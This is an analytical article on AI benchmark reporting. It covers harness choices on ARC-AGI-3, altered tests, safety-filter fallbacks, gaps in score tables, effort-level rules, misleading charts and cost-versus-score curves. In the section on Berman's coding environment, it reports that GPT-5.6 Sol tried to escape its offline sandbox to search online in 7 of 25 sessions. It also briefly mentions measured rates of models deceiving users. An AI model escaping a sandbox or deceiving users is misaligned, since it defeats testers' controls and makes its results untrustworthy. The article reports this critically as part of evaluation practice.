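ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. To reach 100%, it must complete every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished that level. Since the model has to learn the rules as it plays, how much it can remember strongly affects its score.

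GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

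OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and generated about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on its semi-private games, which it does not publish but has to send to the labs' servers during a test. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the lab's own memory features, in this case OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores by effort level:

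| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra does better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness at max effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that an embargoed draft of the launch report gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave a higher one. OpenAI called adjustments between draft and final version normal, pointed to ARC Prize's 99.9% with the more powerful harness, and added that harness, reasoning level and other factors affect results. The change probably came from the reasoning level, because 98.6% matches ARC Prize's result at max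 effort and OpenAI's table shows the best score at any effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score from the max-effort run with the one from the high-effort run.

The larger problem is that OpenAI compares Astra with other models across different harnesses. It lists Astra's 99.9%, from its own harness, in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the official harness. A footnote to Astra's score says that OpenAI's harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't name the settings or give the 62.7% that Astra scored without those changes. TNW had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects to 62.7% against 7.8%. For Opus 5, the closest match is at high effort, the only level that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers for this benchmark. At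 that level, Astra leads by 54.8% to 30.2%. These are still very large leads, and OpenAI could have shown them without mixing harnesses.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize argues that the standard one allows a consistent comparison, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that customers use the settings, so a test without them measures a product nobody would choose. Using the same harness for every model can also put some at a disadvantage, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also raises the possibility that the official test used an older OpenAI-style interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

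ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed a workable rule, reported in the same article. He accepts general settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark, provided testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He rejects any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. An experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handcrafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the high score came largely from the work of the people who built the harness.

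The rule gets harder to apply when the harness is general but much richer. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, with no code written for ARC-AGI-3. 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Opus 5 wrote 269 small programs to analyse the games. It scored 96.2% in one attempt per game and 99.3% with two. When Berman moved the same set-up to Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was 73.7%, and in 7 of 25 sessions Sol tried to get out of its offline environment to look for answers online. Here are the main results side by side:

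| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Berman's coding environment | Public | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
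| GPT-5.6 Sol | Berman's coding environment | Public | 73.7% |

Opus 5 beats Sol in both harnesses where testers ran both models on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the two scores come from different harnesses and different games. The table doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with Astra when both have good memory, because Berman's environment also let Opus 5 write and run code.

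Other labs have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The page gives one number per model and has no column for the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches only the adapter result, so the newer scores probably come from adapters too. Comparing them with Opus 5's 30.2% would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's table.

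### Altered tasks and lifted limits

Labs sometimes change the benchmark itself. They may have good reason to, because many tasks are faulty, but the score then comes from a different test with the same name.

BenchCAD, a benchmark of computer-aided design, is an example. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 95.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 84.3%. In a footnote, OpenAI says the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card for Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's changes removed unfair tasks, Claude would score lower on the original test, and Astra's real lead would be larger than 11.6 points. If they made the test stricter, the lead would be smaller. The footnote doesn't indicate whether the changes raised or lowered Claude's scores, so a reader has to check Anthropic's system card.

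OpenAI handled OSWorld 2.0, the test of ordinary computer use, differently. It did not use Anthropic's results because Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Instead, it took scores only from the benchmark's own ranking, which uses the official settings, and left the cell for Fable 5.1 empty. This is the better solution, though it depends on somebody having run the official version. The row label also gives a version date and the words "offline set", meaning that OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, so the scores are not comparable with those from the full set.

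Descriptions of such changes can also be wrong. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 25, about two weeks after launch. The card had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the tests behind its published scores.

Removing a limit also changes a test. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models. It says this made little difference because the models are fast. On OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, Forlini found that the table showed 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of 5.5% for a time after launch. The 11.5% is now in a footnote. OpenAI considered undoing the change on the grounds that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level not on sale for Sol, but in the footnote it attributes the 5.5% to the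 turn limit and mentions only "similar settings". Readers can't tell from these explanations how much of the difference came from the turn limit and how much from the reasoning level.

A fair choice is to run the official version of the test for every model and publish results from any altered version as an addition. Signs of an altered version are a version number, the words "subset" or "modified", and a footnote on only some of the models in a row. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that labs should also explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a published number.

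### Safety filters and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Mythos 5 is available only to selected organisations and lacks some of the filters that trigger this fallback.

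Benchmarks contain far more science and security tasks than everyday use does, so testers triggered the filters more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its combined index. It counted those answers and ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9, so that score reflects a mixture of the two models, though mostly Fable 5.

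Vals AI, another independent evaluator, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. About two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test had therefore come from Opus 4.8.

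Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, scored the two models' work separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The combined score was 22.0%, below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. The evaluators put the share of refused tasks at about 35%, but that weighting would give a combined score of 21%, so they must have counted refusals differently from tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. Separating the models' work was laborious because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, recorded each switch in a log and not in the answer. Testers who overlooked the log could credit Fable 5 with work it had not done.

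Anthropic's figures allow a cleaner comparison, because its system card gives separate scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on several benchmarks. In R&D World's table of those scores, the two are almost level on SWE-Bench Pro, at 80.3% and 80.0%, and tied at 85.0% on an older version of OSWorld. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scores 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so the filters probably explain why Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points there, compared with 5.3 for Mythos 5. For Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, the table gives a score for Mythos 5 but only an asterisk for Fable 5. Readers who use the Mythos 5 score for Fable 5 would be assuming that the filters never intervened.

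For the next release, Fable 5.1, Anthropic left the safeguards on during testing and counted blocked tasks as zero on OSWorld 2.0, according to Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications. On other benchmarks, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. Anthropic warned that this probably lowered the scores. Blocked tasks also counted as zero for the older Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which may help explain why OpenAI's table lists it at 17.4%, well below the 26.9% of the supposedly weaker Opus 5.

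OpenAI's table handles Claude's filters in three ways. For ExploitGym and the screen-reading test ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores under Fable's name come from Mythos. For a health benchmark, OpenAI had Opus 5 answer the questions Fable 5.1 refused. It left both Fable models out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. Each choice has a footnote and is defensible by itself, but the Fable 5.1 column ends up mixing results from several systems. For example, OpenAI credits Fable 5 with 28.4% on ExploitGym, although Anthropic says Fable 5's filters stop it from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

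OpenAI tested its Astra model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the production safeguards. The version on general release refuses to write working exploits, so the perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't reflect what a customer can do with Astra at launch.

There are good arguments for testing without filters. A regulator's worst case includes somebody stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, and a researcher measuring progress doesn't want a change in company policy to look like a loss of ability. METR (2026) received access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one for this kind of work. But a buyer gets the filters along with the model. If a biology company tests Fable 5 and most of its requests go to Opus 4.8, even an accurate unfiltered score is irrelevant to the company.

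*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a filtered score can go out of date even if the model has not changed, because Anthropic can retune its filters at any time. So a filtered score needs a date. It also needs the share of tasks the filters blocked, the name of any fallback model, and a statement of whether refusals counted as failures. Where a lab can run the model both with and without filters, publishing both scores serves regulators and buyers, and the difference shows how much the filters lower the score.

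## Presenting results in a score table

Most launch reports present results in a score table, usually near the end, so that readers can compare them. The table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 has 40 rows and six columns. It is a good worked example because it is more candid than most but still easy to misread.

### What a table does well

A table can cover computer use, mathematics, medicine and safety without forcing them onto one scale. It also gives exact numbers, so readers can work out details that the height of a bar wouldn't show. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scores 97.6%, both Claude Fable models 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. These are 40, 36 and 30 out of 41, so this version of the benchmark almost certainly has 41 problems, each worth 2.4 points. In the Japanese version of the page, OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 90.2%,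 which is 37 out of 41, one problem more than the 87.8% above.

A table also lets a lab attach a footnote to a single score. In one such footnote, OpenAI discloses that it ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. A reader who suspects that a model favours answers written in its own family's style can then see which scores might be affected. But a score without a footnote may also need explaining. Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has no footnote, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that weaker fallback models produced about 4% of the output in that test.

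Losses are also easier to find in a table than in the text above it. OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the table shows that it trails Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points on the Intelligence Index and by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Astra leads in the other 15 rows that include a score for Fable 5.1.

People can still miss the losses. The launch-day article *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reported that Astra had surpassed Fable 5.1 across the board in OpenAI's tests. The charts at the top of the announcement encourage that reading, because they show five benchmarks chosen by OpenAI and Astra comes first in all five. Its median lead over the best competitor is 10 points on those five benchmarks, compared with 4.6 points across all 27 table rows that include a competitor.

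### The columns and rows of the Astra table

Two of the six columns are for OpenAI's models, three for Anthropic's and one for Google's. They are far from equally full:

| Model | Rows with a score, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |

Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra, which probably explains why its column has fewer scores than Fable 5's. The Google column shows Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may not be the best Google could offer, since Flash is its name for its faster, cheaper models. Gemini 3.8 Flash still beats all three Claude models on GPQA Diamond and on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where it is 0.3 points behind Astra, but it scores only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Eight rows are too few to say how Astra compares with Google's models in general.

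Score tables omit some companies entirely. OpenAI's table shows Astra behind three Anthropic models on the Intelligence Index but has no column for Meta. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis' launch-day finding that Astra also trailed Meta's new model, Muse Spark 1.3, on that index.

The rows, like the columns, need careful reading. A lower number is better in five of them, and OpenAI marks each one. The row for transcribing string quartets is scored from 0 to 1 instead of in percent. A row called "Impossible ExploitGym" has one entry, 100.0% for Astra, and OpenAI doesn't explain what the percentage counts. The figure is presumably the share of cases in which Astra stayed within its limits, since a model can't succeed at an impossible task.

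In-house rows can also use a familiar name for an unfamiliar measure. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra scores 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts their hallucination rates at 51% and 92%. Astra does much better than Sol on both tests, but a customer can't infer from either percentage how often Astra will make something up in ordinary use.

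How models rank can depend on which version of a benchmark is used. OpenAI's row for the Intelligence Index uses v4.1.1, on which Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points, one of OpenAI's two large losses, and leads Sol by 0.3. Six days after publication, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, with Sol 6 points behind. All three models had lost points without any new release, so the index had evidently changed.

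### Ninety-one empty cells

Of the table's 240 cells, 91 contain only a dash. OpenAI uses the same dash whatever the reason, so readers have to work out the reasons from the footnotes, the text and other sources:

| Reason for the blank | Cells | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In-house test | 36 | OpenAI built the test and gives no score for that model |
| Access refused | 6 | A footnote says the Fable models refuse most questions |
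| Result not published | 1 | Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Published result set aside | 1 | A footnote says Anthropic had altered OSWorld 2.0 |
| No reason given | 47 | None |

The in-house count covers the eight rows OpenAI labels "Internal" and three others that it describes in the text as its own work. Only OpenAI could have supplied the scores in these rows, and it did so for Claude models in four of them.

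The refusals affect both Fable models on three biology and chemistry benchmarks. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have blanks in the same rows, but the footnote mentions only Fable. A reader who applies the footnote to the whole row would conclude that Opus 5 and Gemini also refused, which nobody has reported.

Most of the 47 unexplained blanks are probably there because nobody ran the test. Twenty-one are in the Gemini column, and testing another company's model costs money. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result. One blank is for OpenAI's own Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, where neither access nor refusals can have been an obstacle. Astra has its worst loss on that test, and without Sol's score, readers can't see whether Astra improved on its predecessor.

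A blank cell matters most when the missing score belongs to the strongest competitor. Astra's three largest leads are 75.5 points on SRE-Bench, 69.7 on ARC-AGI-3 and 30.0 on ExploitBench, and Opus 5 is the only competitor with a score on any of them. On ExploitGym, OpenAI used Mythos for Fable 5.1's score, which was 30.4%, compared with 22.0% for Opus 5. If the table had included Mythos scores for SRE-Bench and ExploitBench, Astra would probably still have led on both, but by less.

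A translated page can sometimes include results that the English page lacks. The Dutch version of OpenAI's page has a different set of academic benchmarks and an older Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scores 36.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The English table lists Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, with a dash for that benchmark. The Dutch table also includes Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which the English one omits. In the row with tools, it gives the three Claude scores but none for Astra, so readers can't see Astra's 7.8-point loss. The older Gemini model suggests that the Dutch table is an earlier draft. If so, OpenAI deserves credit for adding its own losing score later.

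A missing row is the hardest gap to notice in a score table. OpenAI's launch table, for example, has no row for GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs an adapted version, GDPval-AA v2, and found Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and under the usual formula a 45-point gap means Sol's work would win about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have rated lower because it did less work on each task. The lower rating doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped GDPval because of a bad result, since the two versions differ, but it makes that explanation more plausible than it was at launch.

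### Two rules on effort

Every cell also depends on how hard the model tried. OpenAI's rule is that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page with a score table from November 2026, states that scores show each model's "highest-available effort" unless otherwise noted. The two sound alike, but they can give different numbers. If s(e) is the score at effort level e, then

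OpenAI's number = the largest of s(low), s(medium), s(high), s(xhigh) and s(max)

Anthropic's number = s(max), or s at the highest level the model has

For the same set of runs, OpenAI's number can never be lower than Anthropic's. The two are equal when max effort gives the best score, as one might expect it to. But sometimes more reasoning makes a result worse, or the max-effort run is unlucky. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from high effort, and Anthropic's rule would have given 98.6%. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result slightly, even if the effort levels are equally good.

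Anthropic's rule lets readers know which effort setting produced the score and choose it themselves. Under OpenAI's rule, each row may use a different setting, which the table doesn't identify. But OpenAI's rule comes closer to showing what a model can do at its best, since a customer can turn effort down as well as up.

Anthropic's exceptions make the distinction less clear. In its table, Anthropic labels both Fable models' scores on FrontierCode 2.0 as xhigh effort and Gemini 4 Carbon's as medium, without giving a reason there. If it chose xhigh because the models scored lower at max, it followed OpenAI's rule for those scores, though it disclosed the effort level.

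Both rules are also hard to apply to a competitor's model, because a lab can only report effort levels that somebody has tested. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run at high effort. OpenAI's row therefore compares the best of several runs for Astra with a single level for Opus 5. The gap between the two scores is far too large for this to change their order, but it could change the order in a row where the scores are close.

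### What one number leaves out

Artificial Analysis has since tested Astra at five effort levels on a newer version of its Intelligence Index:

| Effort level | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens written in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| high | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

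A score table shows only Astra's score at max, 57. Readers can't tell from it that customers who leave Astra at its default setting, medium, should expect 52. They also can't see how much more time each added point takes at the higher settings. Going from low to medium adds nine points and three and a half minutes per task, while going from xhigh to max adds two points and almost ten minutes, roughly doubling the time. A different model that scored 57 at both medium and max would have an identical entry in the table.

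Models with equal scores can differ widely in cost. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the September version of the index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Costs were closer on ARC-AGI-3. Willison reports $19,000 for the run behind Astra's 99.9%, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for Sol. Including costs would not have weakened OpenAI's claims in either row, and it would have made the loss in the first row look less severe.

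OpenAI's table also has no margins of error. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a margin next to most scores, and some of these margins exceed 5 points in either direction. In seven of the 27 rows where OpenAI includes a competitor, Astra and the best competitor are within 1.1 points of each other. Without margins, readers can't tell which of these gaps would remain if the tests were run again.

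A score also does not identify which tasks a model failed. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so each failed five problems. They may have failed the same five or ten different ones. If all ten are different, the two models together solved every problem, which would interest a mathematician with access to both.

An index hides more than a single benchmark does, because it averages several. On the September 9 version of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 7 points higher than Sol. It did much better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and somewhat better at answering questions about code, but it scored 68% on DeepSWE, compared with Sol's 72%. A customer whose work resembles DeepSWE could switch to Astra because of its index score and get worse results.

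### Bar charts

Many launch reports also show a few rows of the table as a bar chart, which is quicker to read than the numbers but easier to get wrong.

OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best-known example of a chart whose bars don't match its scores. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* gives the SWE-bench scores on one chart as 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The chart also drew GPT-5's score without extended reasoning, 52.8%, higher than o3's 69.1%. These errors made GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 look much larger.

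The numbers in that chart were right, but the bars were drawn wrong. A second chart, showing how often the models deceived users in coding tasks, had a wrong number. It labelled GPT-5 50.0% and o3 47.4%, but GPT-5 had the shorter bar. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup" and referred people to the charts in the announcement. Viewers could catch both mistakes because each chart showed bars and numbers that didn't match.

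A more common distortion involves no mistake at all. If the vertical axis starts at c instead of zero, two scores a and b produce bars with a height ratio of

(a − c) / (b − c)

On GPQA Diamond, Astra scores 96.0% and Fable 5 scores 92.6%. In a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, Astra's bar is 4% taller than Fable 5's. It is 2.3 times as tall if the axis starts at 90, and nearly seven times as tall if it starts at 92.

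Labs have a reasonable case for cutting the axis on a nearly saturated benchmark, since bars drawn from zero would all look about the same. A small gap near the top can also matter more than it seems. Astra gets 4.0% of the questions wrong and Fable 5 gets 7.4% wrong, so Astra makes a little over half as many errors. But cut bars suggest a difference in ability that no measurement supports. A lab can instead chart the error rates from zero, or use dots, which don't lead readers to compare heights.

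### Checking a table, in order

The following checks start with the quickest. The example is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which OpenAI lists Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%.

1. Read the row label for the version, any subset, the tools allowed and whether higher is better. Fable 5 scores 44.5% in this row and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so mixing up versions would be a disaster.
2. See which models are missing. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest general release, but Meta is absent and Google has only a Flash model.
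3. Look for blanks in the row, especially if the lead is large. This row has none.
4. Read the footnotes on both cells. Here there are none, so the harness and the treatment of blocked tasks are unknown, and the next place to look is the system cards.
5. Find the rule on effort. Astra's score is its best at any level, and OpenAI doesn't name the level.
6. Compare the gap with the likely spread between runs. A lead of 2.1 points without margins isn't convincing by itself.
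7. Look for the same comparison from somebody else. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra and 52% for Fable 5.1, so the lead is probably real. The same check goes against OpenAI on DeepSWE, where its table has Astra 1.4 points ahead of Sol and Artificial Analysis has it 4 points behind.
8. Find out what the score cost. On the Coding Agent Index, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra at max effort costs $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1.

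## Deciding whether one score is enough

A score table loses little by omitting spending if a larger budget would hardly change the scores. But if a score was still rising when the tester stopped, it depends partly on the stopping point, so readers need to see the score at several levels of spending.

### Why scores rise with spending

A model can use extra tokens to reason for longer before it answers, which gives it a chance to find a mistake, break a hard step into easier ones or abandon an approach that isn't working. With tools, it can also run its code, read the error message and fix the bug. The harness can let it submit another answer after a failure, or start several attempts in parallel and choose among them.

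Retries can raise a score greatly without any improvement in the model. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Voting on parallel attempts stops helping after far fewer attempts. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives the example of the Minerva model, whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with a majority vote. The gains from voting level off before 100 attempts.

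Longer attempts help mainly because long tasks need more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens (tokens grow as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0). A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and each increase lets models complete a few more. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

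Because of this pattern, cost plots usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each tenfold increase in cost takes up the same width. Eventually the score plateaus, and more spending hardly raises it. The remaining tasks may be too hard for the model or faulty, or the harness may end attempts at a turn limit. METR (2026) expects that on most tasks today, AI agents' curves flatten more than people's do.

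### How cost got into launch reports

Academics made the case for reporting cost before the labs took it up. In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, searched through alternative solutions or reflected on their errors. The researchers compared them with much simpler strategies. One reran a model up to five times, slightly increasing the randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests.

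This crude strategy was about as accurate as the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more, and the third over 50 times more. The researchers concluded that evaluations have to control for cost even when money doesn't matter, because otherwise a researcher can't tell whether a higher score came from a better idea or from more retries. HumanEval is an easy benchmark, and they accept that the elaborate methods may help on harder ones.

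Two months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two charts showing that its accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose with the computing power used to train it and with the computing power used to answer. On the 2024 contest, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the answer was chosen by a vote across 64 attempts, and 93% when another model picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

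The o1 charts advertised a new way to improve a model and were little help in judging what an answer would cost. Their axis showed computing power, with no dollars, and OpenAI ran most of its other tests of o1 at the maximum setting. The benchmark owner ARC Prize was the one to insist on prices. In mid-2025 ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* demanded that all benchmark reports use two axes, because labs can buy accuracy. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," it declared. Some of its results on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of puzzles, make the point well:

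| System | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | $200 | 75.7% |
| o3 (high) | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| o3-pro (high) | $4.16 | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.037 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.569 | 33.0% |

OpenAI's o3-preview leads by 15 points but costs 400 times as much as o3. OpenAI's o3-pro costs eight times as much as o3 and scores slightly lower, while Google's Flash model matches its Pro model at a fifteenth of the price. A table of scores alone would rank o3-preview first without showing that almost nobody could afford to use it.

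Anthropic included cost charts in its launch reports for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. It reported that Fable 5 had the highest score of any frontier model on the coding benchmark FrontierCode "even at medium effort", a claim it could make only because it had tested several effort levels. The Opus 5 charts had an obvious commercial purpose. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) mentions business customers' growing concern about their AI bills, and Opus 5 came close to Fable 5's scores at half the price per token. On OSWorld 2.0, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Such charts favor labs with cheap, capable models, so a lab with an expensive model may prefer to publish a table.

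Some reports still give a single score per model even when they have the data for a curve. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's score at its best effort level, after running it five times at every available level. On the hardest 50 tasks, Opus 4.8 leads with 13.4% and GPT-5.5 has 6.3%. The text adds that GPT-5.5 uses up to four times fewer tokens and offers a better balance of cost and intelligence, but the scores don't show this. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also charts each model at its best effort level, but identifies that level only in the downloadable data.

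### Brown's argument and GPT-5.5

In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown says single benchmark numbers stopped making sense once people could improve a model's answers by prompting it to reason step by step. He finds reporting them for reasoning models "kind of silly" and thinks the practice continues because people expect it. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes replacing single numbers with curves of performance against computing power.

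Brown's argument starts with the growing range of possible spending. He says in his lecture that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and today's harnesses can keep models working for days or weeks. One score covers only one point in that range. The expensive end also matters to people who can't afford it yet, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A curve can therefore give early warning of what will soon be cheap. This is especially important in safety tests, where budgets are usually small.

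His example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Brown's point is that the model looked little better than GPT-5.4 in the launch table but much better at equal tokens. The table, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), includes these results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 |
| Toolathlon | 54.6% | 55.6% | 1.0 |
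| BrowseComp | 82.7% | 84.4% | 1.7 |
| GDPval | 83.0% | 84.9% | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 |

The first four gains are small but the last two are not, so "little better" describes only part of the table. OpenAI also states that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and an internal coding benchmark. Suppose GPT-5.4 needed 100,000 tokens per task to score 57.7% and GPT-5.5 needed 60,000 to score 58.6%. If a tester stopped GPT-5.4 at 60,000 tokens too, it would score less than 57.7%, provided its score was still rising at that point. GPT-5.5's lead at equal tokens would then be larger than 0.9 points. How much larger depends on how quickly GPT-5.4's score rises with more tokens, which the table doesn't show.

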